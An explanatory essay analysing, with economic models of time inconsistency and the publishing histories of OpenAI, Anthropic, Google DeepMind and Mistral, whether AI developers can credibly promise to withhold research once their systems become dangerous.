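# Can AI developers be trusted to stop publishing once their systems grow powerful?

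## What have AI developers said about publishing less as AI grows stronger?

AI companies have traditionally published much of their research. Their scientists wrote papers on how they had trained a system, posted code and presented results at conferences, as academics do. Over the past decade, some of these companies have also said that they expect or intend to close later, because an AI system might one day be so powerful that instructions for building it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Closing here means no longer publishing methods or findings that the developer once published or would once have published.

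Whether anyone should rely on such statements depends partly on developers' incentives. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when adopted, but its maker will prefer to drop it when the time comes to act, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. A company that sincerely means to stop publishing could still have good reasons to continue once its systems become dangerous. It could also stop early to protect a product and describe the decision as caution. How much either possibility matters depends on what developers have committed to, which is less than the word "promise" suggests.

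### Four things a developer can open or close

A developer makes at least four separate decisions about what to make available, so "open" and "closed" are too coarse as labels. It can publish its methods, meaning the algorithms, training recipes and code behind a system. It can publish findings, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities. It can release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model. And it can sell access, letting customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

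Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued early on that there is no single scale running from open to secret. Krakovna counted papers, data and source code as technical information, and goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards as strategic information, and wanted a separate judgment on each. Papers seemed safer to share than code, because rebuilding a working system from a paper alone is hard. (That argument weakens as AI systems get better at writing code.)

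The largest developers now take quite different positions on these decisions. In July 2026 Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Google signed although its research arm, Google DeepMind, had by then been holding back papers for more than a year. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that open-weights models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but that nobody can withdraw weights after release. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic prefers to control access. Through Project Glasswing, it lets vetted organisations use its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws,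 but The Next Web reported that they do not get the weights.

Developers may also restrict what outsiders can publish about their models, and even who can use them. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were concerned about trade secrets. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a November 2026 Axios story that people at the same two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

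A promise to publish less concerns methods and findings, so a developer could keep it and still release model weights, from which outsiders can learn a good deal. It therefore matters which of these decisions a statement covers, and many statements are vague about this.

### From the founding of OpenAI to its Charter

Of the AI developers, OpenAI has the longest written record on this question. It began as a non-profit in December 2015, and in its founding announcement OpenAI (2015) wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. This did not oblige researchers to publish, but OpenAI gave no hint in the post that the openness might be temporary.

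Three weeks later, the founders were privately discussing how their openness would end. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, arguing that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He pointed to a blog post making that case. Musk forwarded the message to colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied. The exchange later entered the record in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and the full text is in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

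Sutskever began by restating the blog post's worry. If AI improves very suddenly past a certain point (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a developer that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever did not dispute this, and wrote that as OpenAI came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk's full reply was "Yup".

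In this email, Sutskever gave safety as his reason for closing later and, in brackets, hiring as his reason for being open now. He did not explain why the need to hire would fade as the danger grew, or say what level of capability should trigger the change. The message was private, so no outsider could have relied on it or complained if OpenAI ignored it. OpenAI (2024) later quoted it publicly to show that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing the most advanced AI, but the main text of the post ended the quotation at "share the science" and omitted the clause about recruitment.

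OpenAI soon expressed a milder version of this idea in material meant for outsiders. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker saying that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. An undated mission page, from when OpenAI was still a non-profit with 60 full-time staff, said "We will not keep information private for private benefit," but added that in the long term OpenAI expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private over safety concerns. The quoted sentence is the closest these early texts come to a real promise, which is to stay open unless safety requires otherwise.

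In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles still on its website, OpenAI committed itself to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that these goods "today" include most of its AI research, then added the line that people tend to cite as a promise to publish less: "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It expected the same concerns to make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important.

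### Forecast, policy and promise

The main verb of that sentence is "expect", which makes it a forecast. If a forecast turns out wrong, its maker has made a mistake but has not broken a promise. The sentence also has "concerns" reducing the publishing, rather than a person or committee at OpenAI deciding to withhold anything. OpenAI specified no event or measurement that would trigger the change, and no penalty if the change never comes. Even the half about safety research commits OpenAI to little, since it expected the *importance* of sharing such work to increase, and a company can believe that without sharing more. The mission page's line about private benefit has no counterpart in the Charter.

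A policy is a rule that an organisation currently follows. Outsiders can compare it with what the organisation does, but the organisation can usually change it at any time. A promise commits its maker to a future act and gives someone grounds for complaint if the maker doesn't follow through. A complete conditional promise specifies who will withhold what, when they will do so, and who will check. A hypothetical example would be: "Once an outside evaluator finds that one of our models can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, we will publish no training methods for that model or its successors. A committee with a majority of outside members will rule on exceptions, and the evaluator will report each year on whether we complied." People could dispute every part of this promise, but they could still tell whether the company had kept it.

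No developer's statement quoted in this section comes close, though OpenAI's founders once considered a firmer rule. In November 2015 Sam Altman proposed to Musk, his co-chair, that the bylaws should require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts should refer to the rule. That plan specified who would decide and would have given the rule some basis in contract law, and the later public texts on publishing do neither. The Charter's wording on publishing is also weaker than that of a neighbouring clause on when OpenAI would stop competing with another project, which opens with "we commit" and includes a sample trigger.

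A forecast may have been all that anyone could honestly offer in 2018, since nobody knew which results would turn out to be dangerous and a precise trigger might have been badly wrong. The sentence also gave other researchers some notice that the openness was provisional, though notice is much weaker than a commitment. By April 2026, even that notice was missing from OpenAI's newest statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which has no clause on publishing research. The Charter's other expectation, about sharing safety research, has fared somewhat better. In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog, OpenAI promised to share safety work that would otherwise have gone unpublished, including unfinished ideas.

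### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the companies that never opened

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, was already withholding some of its research by 2023. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, and includes work that makes language models more efficient. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways of training systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and tries to understand what goes on inside the models. Anthropic said it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but that it would keep releasing safety research regularly.

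Anthropic gave a reason for this policy, which already applied in 2023. Unlike a plan to change course later, it doesn't require the company to give up a habit of publishing capabilities research. However, the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic named nobody outside the company who would check them. The line between safety and capabilities research is also blurry. Anthropic classed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as safety research, while acknowledging a frequent debate over whether it "really" was, given that it also generates economic value. A developer that draws this line for itself can publish a good deal of commercially useful work as safety, or withhold safety work as capabilities. Anthropic also gives up less under this policy than a university would, because a company that sells access to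 its models has an ordinary business reason to keep its training methods from competitors. An outsider cannot easily separate that motive from the stated one.

The same document gives a small example of how caution can depend on rivals, though it concerns public access to a model rather than publishing. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It began deployment once other companies' progress had narrowed the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems.

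Google DeepMind first predicted that open publishing might end and later made publishing less its policy, but as far as its public statements show, it never promised to do so. In early 2022 it published a paper on its Chinchilla model, which showed that much of the industry was training models inefficiently and how to get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME, in a profile published in January 2023, that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether releasing the paper would be unethical, since less scrupulous firms could use the result. DeepMind went ahead, in part because "we weren't the only people to know". This is about as close as the public record comes to a developer applying a safety test to a capabilities paper. In the same interview, Hassabis complained of "freeloaders", including nation states, who read what others publish and contribute nothing,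 and he suggested that the industry's open publishing culture might soon have to end. He gave no date or threshold, and his reasons mixed security with a complaint about fairness.

Two years later, open publishing at DeepMind had ended, at least in part. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers about generative AI face a six-month embargo. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer papers, the 2017 work behind today's language models. These details came from staff, so outsiders have no official text to hold the company to. Hassabis,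 who ten years earlier had warned Musk that openness was dangerous, was giving a plainer reason by January 2026. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that with "so much commercial pressure" companies could no longer be as open about some of their research, which he called a shame but understandable.

Many newer AI companies do not regularly publish research. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, described a study in which the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion that existed at some time between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. OpenAI alone accounted for almost 40% of the citations, although only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or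 more qualifying papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of their work, so it overstates how little they publish. Still, only a developer that already publishes can promise to stop later, and that group is fairly small.

### Why open first, and closed for which reason?

The argument for publishing less as AI grows stronger is that, while systems are weak, publishing does little harm, attracts researchers, lets others find errors and keeps a handful of companies from monopolising the technology. Once systems are strong, the same papers could help a reckless or malicious group build something dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view in 2016, that technical openness is good in the short term but can be bad in the long term. Sutskever put the argument in terms of capability in a talk at Stanford (transcript in Stanford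 eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). He thought open-sourcing less capable systems was a great thing, but that it would be "obviously irresponsible" to release an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, from renting the space to hiring the technicians. He allowed that people could debate where the line falls between those two.

OpenAI had already become much less open by the time of that talk. It launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and said little about how it had built the model. Sutskever told *The Verge*, in a passage reproduced on downes.ca, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", and that this would change. At Stanford the interviewer asked whether safety or the need for money from Microsoft and others had driven the decision. Sutskever replied that capability was not yet high enough for safety to be the driver, and that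 the field was in "the competitive phase". OpenAI could argue that staying ahead serves its mission, since its Charter states that the company must be at the cutting edge to be effective. But it is hard for outsiders to distinguish this from the private benefit that the old mission page had ruled out.

OpenAI's forecast of less publishing came true early, and for a reason the Charter's sentence did not mention. Counting papers will not show when, or whether, safety becomes the main motive, because fear of rivals and fear of misuse both lead companies to publish less. A more informative test would be whether a developer withholds a result because it is dangerous, even when publishing it would bring recruits, prestige or customers.

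## Why can a sincere promise fail when its time comes?

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, economists studying saving, bargaining and inflation worked out how people can sincerely make a plan and later prefer to abandon it, a problem called time inconsistency. Most of their reasoning also applies to AI publishing.

### Plans that their own makers abandon

The oldest version of this problem concerns a single person. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined someone who has a fixed stock of wealth to use up over a period and picks the spending plan that looks best today. If free to reconsider, this person would usually depart from the plan, even if all their expectations about their future desires and means proved correct. This happens because people give less weight to pleasures that are further off, and the relative weights shift as the dates approach.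 Someone may barely mind waiting from month twelve to month thirteen, but find waiting from today until next month a real sacrifice. That person will gladly plan to start saving in a year, and a year later will want to put it off again. Strotz showed that the problem disappears only if people discount the future at a constant rate, so that the relative importance of any two future dates stays the same as they approach.

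Strotz saw two sensible responses for someone who knows this about themselves. They can precommit, by removing the later option or arranging a penalty for taking it. (Strotz took his own academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he gave up some interest on the money.) Or they can choose the best plan that they will actually carry out, which he called consistent planning. An AI developer can likewise bind itself in advance, or promise to withhold only as much as it expects to want to withhold when the time comes.

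An impatient company could follow Strotz's pattern, for example by always planning to start withholding papers after the next funding round. But a promise to stop publishing later can fail even if the company discounts the future at a constant rate, because other people act on the promise before the company has to keep it.

### What changes once people have acted on a promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that governments face this problem. They called a policy consistent if it is the government's best choice at every date, given what people have already done and assuming the government will choose the same way later. The best overall plan often fails this test. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. A government can announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there, but if people build anyway,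 protecting them becomes the better policy. People expect this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees.

Their patent example is closer to AI research. Before an invention exists, a government wants inventors to expect patent protection, because the prospect of monopoly profits encourages them to invest in research. Once the invention exists, the money is already spent, and the efficient policy is to let everyone copy the result. A government that decided afresh each time would never grant a patent, and inventors would expect this. Kydland and Prescott did not think governments behave this way, and wrote that few people would take the case-by-case policy seriously for patents, where economists ask instead how long protection should last. They objected that economists were recommending the same case-by-case choice for inflation, where the flaw was harder to see.

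The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to their Nobel prize, describes a version of the problem with only two periods. In the first, people decide how much to save or invest, based on what they expect the government to do in the second. A government that could fix its later policy in advance would consider how that policy affects these early decisions. A government that chooses only when the second period arrives has no reason to, because it can no longer influence them. So it chooses differently, and anyone who understands its position expects this. The Academy stressed that this requires neither a conflict of interest between the government and its citizens nor an unforeseen event. Kydland and Prescott also ruled out short-sightedness as the explanation, since a policymaker can weigh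 the entire future correctly and still act this way.

A developer can benefit from promising, while its systems are still weak, to stop publishing once they grow powerful. A researcher who worries about misuse may take a job there, a donor may give money, and a legislator may decide that a law on dangerous publications can wait. Years later, the developer has a dangerous result and must decide whether to publish it. By then the researcher has done the work and the developer has spent the donation. It keeps these benefits whether or not it publishes, so they give it no reason to honor the promise.

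The usual remedy is to change the later choice in advance. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 but who would like to pay $16,000. Merely saying that he will go no higher convinces nobody. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Now it is true that he won't go higher, and he can prove it. Schelling saw a weakness in this device: the seller can go to the third party and offer a small sum for releasing the buyer from the bet. A penalty works better if nobody can talk or pay its holder out of collecting it. (Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and not from the book itself.)

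Schelling thought promises raise a similar problem. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Without it, few people would lend to the company or sign a contract with it, because they would have no remedy if it cheated. It is hard to see what anyone could sue over in the OpenAI Charter's statement that OpenAI expects to publish less.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defined a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that going back on it would be impossible or costly, and called a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. But people sometimes believe promises that the maker will have every reason to break, so whether others believe a developer's promise to stop publishing matters less than what the developer will want when the time comes to keep it.

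### Broken promises of other kinds

Suppose a developer makes a promise like the earlier hypothetical one about biological weapons, and five years later it publishes a training method it had said it would withhold. Its leaders may have made the promise in bad faith, never meaning to keep it. Or they may have meant it, but new owners who care less about harm to outsiders have taken over. Or the company may have new information, such as tests showing that the method is harmless or evidence that somebody has already leaked it.

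In a case of time inconsistency, the same leaders, with the same values, get the kind of dangerous result they expected and face the gains and losses they expected. They publish anyway because they already have whatever the promise was going to bring them.

The remedies differ too. Hiring honest executives helps against bad faith but does little if they will face the wrong incentives later. Publishing because of new evidence may need no remedy. Kydland and Prescott noted that a plan can allow for uncertainty by making each decision depend on what people observe. For instance, a developer could promise to publish if an outside evaluator finds the method harmless, so publishing on that finding would keep the promise.

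In practice these cases are hard to tell apart, because a company tempted to break its promise has a motive to find new evidence for doing so. Schelling observed that anyone who retreats from a commitment needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of what the commitment meant. A developer will have such an excuse if it judges for itself whether its method is still dangerous.

A plan to behave differently later isn't always a trick. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's plans to act responsibly at some indefinite later point with a hypothetical statement by ExxonMobil. It argues that OpenAI's version is more believable, since there are real arguments for an AI company to move fast at first and become careful later. Good arguments for switching make it more likely that the company is sincere, but it may no longer want to switch when the time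 comes.

### A model with made-up numbers

A small model helps to pin down when the problem arises. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

There are two dates. At the early date, a developer says that it will withhold its dangerous methods, and it gains *A* if people believe it. At the later date, it has such a method and decides whether to publish. The other quantities are:

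- *B*, what the developer gains from publishing, such as prestige, recruits and useful follow-up work by outsiders
- *C*, the commercial value of keeping the method secret
- *H*, the expected harm to the world if the developer publishes
- *m*, the share of that harm which withholding prevents (less than 1 if, say, a rival might publish the same thing)
- *a*, the weight that the developer gives to harm, from 0 if it doesn't care to 1 if it counts all of the harm as its own loss

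Publishing is then worth *B* − *aH* to the developer. Withholding is worth *C* − *a*(1 − *m*)*H*, since part of the harm happens anyway. The difference between the two is the temptation to publish:

*G* = *B* − *C* − *amH*

*A* does not appear in this formula because the developer has already collected it, but it matters at the early date. Promising and then withholding gains the developer *A* but gives up *G*, so this plan is worth *A* − *G* more than publishing without a promise. If *G* is between 0 and *A*, the promise is time-inconsistent, meaning that the developer is glad to make it at the early date but would rather break it at the later one.

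Suppose *B* = 10, *C* = 3, *a* = 0.1, *m* = 0.5, *H* = 60 and *A* = 6. Withholding prevents harm of 30, which the developer counts as 3, so *G* is 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. At the early date the plan is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so a developer would sincerely want to adopt it. At the later date only the temptation of 4 remains, so the developer publishes. The rest of the world suffers an extra 30 in harm, while the developer gains 7 before counting its own concern for that harm.

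Changing one number at a time gives quite different cases:

| Case | *B* | *C* | *G* | Result (with *A* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10 | 3 | 4 | The promise is worth making, but the developer later breaks it |
| Secrecy is worth more | 10 | 9 | −2 | The developer closes without any promise |
| Publishing is worth more | 20 | 3 | 14 | The promise was never worth keeping |

When secrecy is worth 9 to the developer, its promise to stop publishing is safe to believe but adds nothing, because the developer would withhold the method anyway. OpenAI similarly said little about how it built GPT-4, for reasons Sutskever described as mainly competitive. An observer who saw only that the developer had stopped publishing might think the promise was the cause.

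When publishing is worth 20, the developer would lose 14 and gain 6 by keeping its promise. A developer that understood this would refuse to make the promise, and one that made it anyway would be mistaken or insincere. The plan looks bad at both dates, so this isn't time inconsistency.

So far the developer's audience has believed whatever it heard. If the audience can work out that *G* is 4, it will not believe the promise in the base case, and the developer never receives *A*. Compared with publishing without making a promise, the developer gains 6 if it fools people, 2 if it can bind itself, and 0 if nobody believes it. A sincere developer should therefore want a way to bind itself, regardless of what outsiders want.

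A penalty of at least 4 for publishing would leave the developer with nothing to gain from breaking its word. If the penalty works, the developer never incurs it. Handing the decision to a board with different incentives can have the same effect. Strotz thought that uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities keeps people from binding themselves more often, since they will give something up to keep their options open. A developer that doesn't yet know which methods will prove dangerous has the same reason to hesitate before binding itself, or to ask for an escape clause.

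A promise to close later is, by itself, weak evidence that a developer will do so. Rosenstock (2023) pointed out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that companies can signal good intentions without changing their behaviour much, and that a declared commitment to behave ethically cannot show ethical intent by itself. In the table, the developer facing a temptation of 4 and the one facing 14 could publish the same promise.

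The developer's concern for others makes a large difference. In the base case the temptation vanishes once *a* reaches about 0.23, so a company that counted even a quarter of the harm as its own loss would keep the promise unaided. But even when *a* is 1, and the developer counts all of the harm, the promise can be time-inconsistent, rather like the policy of Kydland and Prescott's well-meaning government. If *H* is only 10, for example, *G* is 10 − 3 − 5 = 2, which still lies between 0 and *A*.

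Whether danger makes these promises easier to keep depends on which of *B*, *C* and *H* grows fastest, and nobody can currently measure any of them well. The promises apply only when systems are dangerous, which is when *H* is high, and a rise in *H* from 60 to 140 would remove the temptation completely if everything else stayed fixed. However, a method behind a very powerful system would probably also bring more prestige if published and more money if kept secret. If *B*, *C* and *H* all double, *G* doubles too, from 4 to 8. The model also treats the company as one person, whereas its investors, executives and researchers will disagree about *a*.

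### When is reputation enough?

The penalty for breaking a promise can be a loss of trust rather than a court's punishment. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, studied a monetary authority, such as a central bank, that has promised low inflation. In any period, it could create more inflation than people expect to get a burst of employment or extra government revenue. They called this gain the temptation. The enforcement is what the bank expects to lose later because people no longer trust it, discounted to the present. The bank keeps its promise if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation.

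"Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy" describes a basic model in which people distrust a central bank for one period after it breaks a promise, then forgive it. This punishment is too weak to support a promise of zero inflation, because the loss next period is the same size as the gain today and the bank gives next period a little less weight. The bank could still make a weaker promise credibly. If it values next period at 90% of this one, it could promise about a twentieth of the inflation it would choose if nobody trusted it. For AI developers, this suggests that a narrow promise to withhold a few especially dangerous methods might hold where a sweeping one would not.

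Now suppose that a developer that breaks its promise to close loses 1 in every later period, because recruits, partners and regulators trust it less. Let *d* be the value it puts on next period relative to this one. The total loss is then *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*). This must be at least 4 to offset a temptation of 4, so *d* must be at least 0.8. A developer with *d* = 0.9 faces a loss of 9 and keeps its promise. At *d* = 0.7 the loss is only about 2.3, and the developer publishes.

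Those figures apply if the developer will always need its good name. If it expects to need it for only five more periods, the loss from a breach at *d* = 0.9 falls from 9 to about 3.7, and the promise fails. Six periods would be just enough. Barro and Gordon noted that a chance that the relationship will end works like heavier discounting. With a 15% chance each period that trust will stop mattering, a *d* of 0.9 effectively becomes 0.765. The loss from a breach is then about 3.3, again too little to sustain the promise.

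A known final period makes the problem even worse. If a developer faces the same temptation repeatedly, nobody can punish it for a breach in the final period, so everyone expects one. Good behaviour in the period before that cannot earn it any trust, so the reason to behave well disappears there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Barro and Gordon mentioned one possible way out. If people are unsure of a policymaker's real preferences, it may keep its word for some time to appear trustworthy, even if the end date is known. But that motive would also weaken as the end approached.

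Central banks generally expect to exist indefinitely. An AI developer might not, and it would have to keep a promise to stop publishing when its outlook may be changing fastest. A company about to build a system that outperforms people at most work might think its position will soon be secure whatever anyone thinks of it, or it might fear that a rival is about to make it irrelevant. In either case, it would have less time left to benefit from a good reputation. On the other hand, a company about to become very powerful may have more reason to keep governments on its side, because they could regulate it or take it over. But then it would be keeping its promise more because of the threat of government action than because of reputation in the ordinary sense.

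Outsiders also need to be able to see whether the developer has kept its word. Schelling wrote that pledging one's reputation requires both the commitment and the outcome to be public. If a developer breaks its promise by publishing, outsiders can easily see the breach, provided they agree on which methods the promise covered. It is much harder to see that a promise has been kept, because a company that has suppressed a dangerous paper looks, from outside, just like one that never had such a paper. The company therefore earns little trust for its restraint, so it has less trust to lose by breaking the promise.

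Schelling suggested that parties who do not trust each other split a large bargain into small ones, so that each can test the other at little risk. A developer could similarly withhold a few less important methods now and let an outside reviewer confirm that it had done so. Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing capabilities research might have built a record of restraint if someone outside the company had been checking.

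The penalty of 1 per period may be an overestimate. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI companies design their own voluntary safety commitments, judge their own compliance, revise the terms unilaterally and do not have to justify their decisions to any forum. Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to determine how long people would go on punishing a breach, and there is even less evidence for AI companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, even if it genuinely wants to. This is too strong as a general rule, because a patient developer with enough reputation at stake, or one whose secrets are valuable enough, would keep a promise to stop publishing without such enforcement. The claim is more plausible for a developer that faces a strong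 temptation to break its promise and expects a short future.

### Opening first and closing later

There is still a serious case for publishing now and closing later. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom worried chiefly that openness would make the race to build advanced AI tighter. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader can't slow down without risking its lead. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months of extra work once the system is ready. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to one that skips it. Bostrom's slides from about the same time, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower in a world with little openness, and a few months ahead in a world with a lot.

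This worry applies mainly to the final stage. Bostrom reasoned that if dangerous systems are still far off, whatever a developer publishes today would probably have spread widely before they arrive anyway. So a project might gain the near-term benefits of openness with little long-term harm, as long as it can stop publishing in time. The argument does not justify publishing a method that will still confer an advantage when systems become dangerous, and it gets weaker as that point approaches.

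Bostrom also saw a drawback to keeping the option of closing. One of the main reasons to want openness is the hope that it will stop a small group from monopolising the benefits of advanced AI, but he wrote that reversible openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". A credible promise to share would require openness that the developer cannot end, which conflicts with a promise to close. A promise to close has a related problem, which Bostrom did not discuss, because a developer that is free to close whenever it likes is also free to delay closing, or to close and then reopen.

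In a footnote, Bostrom added that starting out open may carry an opportunity cost if it is easier to switch from closed to open than the other way round. It clearly is easier for existing work, because a company can publish a secret at any time but can't recall a paper. This is less obvious for future work, since managers can in principle stop publication tomorrow. Whether their researchers would resist depends on what they have come to expect.

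That is one way early openness could become locked in. Bostrom thought this might happen through a cultural norm, or through commitments that developers could not easily back out of. He saw some good in it, because developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. But it weakens a promise to close later. Suppose that years of publishing raise the value of continuing to publish, *B*, from 10 to 13. The temptation then rises from 4 to 7, which is more than the 6 that the developer gained from being believed, so the promise is no longer worth making.

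The natural reply is that a developer can share the benefits of AI without sharing the science, as Sutskever told Musk in 2016. Bostrom similarly recommends "openness for now" in his slides, along with building the ability to withhold science and algorithms until they are safe to share and making a credible commitment to share benefits and influence. In his paper, he lists some measures that might align developers' interests: cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures, pledges of collaboration, and shared principles that advanced AI should serve the common good.

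This reply removes the need to publish dangerous methods for the sake of fairness. But it relies on a second promise, to share the benefits, and a developer that has won the race may gain a great deal by breaking that one too. Pledges and principles would do little to change its mind. Cross-holdings of stock are more reliable, because the other companies would already own their shares and would not depend on the winner's goodwill. The companies would need to exchange shares early, while nobody knows who will win, since a clear leader would have little reason to agree.

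## Does commercial interest make developers close, and do they close the right things?

A developer that gains more from secrecy than from publishing will stop publishing whether or not it has promised to. Whether AI companies are in that position depends on how they make money and what they would be keeping secret. The same company can have strong reasons to hide its training methods and equally strong reasons to give away its model weights.

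### What secrecy and publishing are worth

Secrecy benefits a company mostly by delaying its rivals. A company that finds a better way to train models can charge more or win more customers until its rivals find it too. The commercial value of keeping the method secret is roughly the extra months of lead multiplied by the extra profit per month. In a hypothetical case, if a company makes an extra $40 million in profit each month while it is ahead, and publishing would let rivals catch up in three months instead of eight, secrecy is worth about $200 million.

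Secrecy also hides weaknesses, since customers can't hold a flaw against a product if only its maker knows about it. And it can reduce legal risk. When OpenAI declined to describe the data behind GPT-4, Mollman (2023) suggested in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* that copyright might be one reason. Companies train such models on huge amounts of internet material, and a group of artists was already suing three AI start-ups over it.

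The rewards of publishing are less direct. Outsiders who use a method find its faults and improve it, and the company can adopt their improvements for free. If enough people build on its code, that code becomes a standard and new tools work with it first. A company that sells chips or cloud computing gains whenever more people run AI models, whoever designed them. Publishing can also bring prestige. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that over 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used it. Google didn't sell protein structures, so it gave up little revenue by sharing them.

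A company can wait for these rewards more easily if it has another source of income. Google's cash flow let DeepMind's scientists do basic research without worrying much about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). That arrangement came under strain when chatbots began to threaten Google's search business, which supplied much of the cash.

### A seller of access and a company built on downloads

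OpenAI earns its money mainly by selling access to models that stay on its own machines. Customers don't need to know how a model was trained to use it, so OpenAI loses few sales by withholding the method. Altman wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was "relatively small". A company that spends so far beyond its income has to persuade investors that it will stay ahead of its rivals, and publishing its best methods would make that harder.

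But part of OpenAI's lead comes from its users rather than from secret methods. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said that feedback from ChatGPT's users had helped to refine GPT-4 (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). More users give more feedback, which improves the model and attracts still more users. A rival could read every OpenAI paper and still not have those users. If advantages like this matter a lot, a company that sells access to its models loses less by publishing than the $200 million example suggests.

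Mistral, a French company best known for models that anyone can download, sells cloud-hosted versions of its models, tools for building custom ones, and an agent that customers can run on their own premises (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). In April it forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of 2026, and in September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. In its funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral told customers that they would never be "locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability".

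If Mistral stopped releasing weights, it would lose much of what sets it apart from larger American rivals. It would lose far less by keeping its methods secret. A bank that wants to run a model on its own hardware needs the weights but not the methods used to train it. Mistral also sells tools for training custom models, so some of its know-how is itself a product. In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave both Mistral and OpenAI zero points for disclosure of basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

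Mistral could therefore keep a promise to stop publishing methods almost as easily as OpenAI could. But a promise to stop releasing weights might ruin Mistral, while it would do little harm to OpenAI's business.

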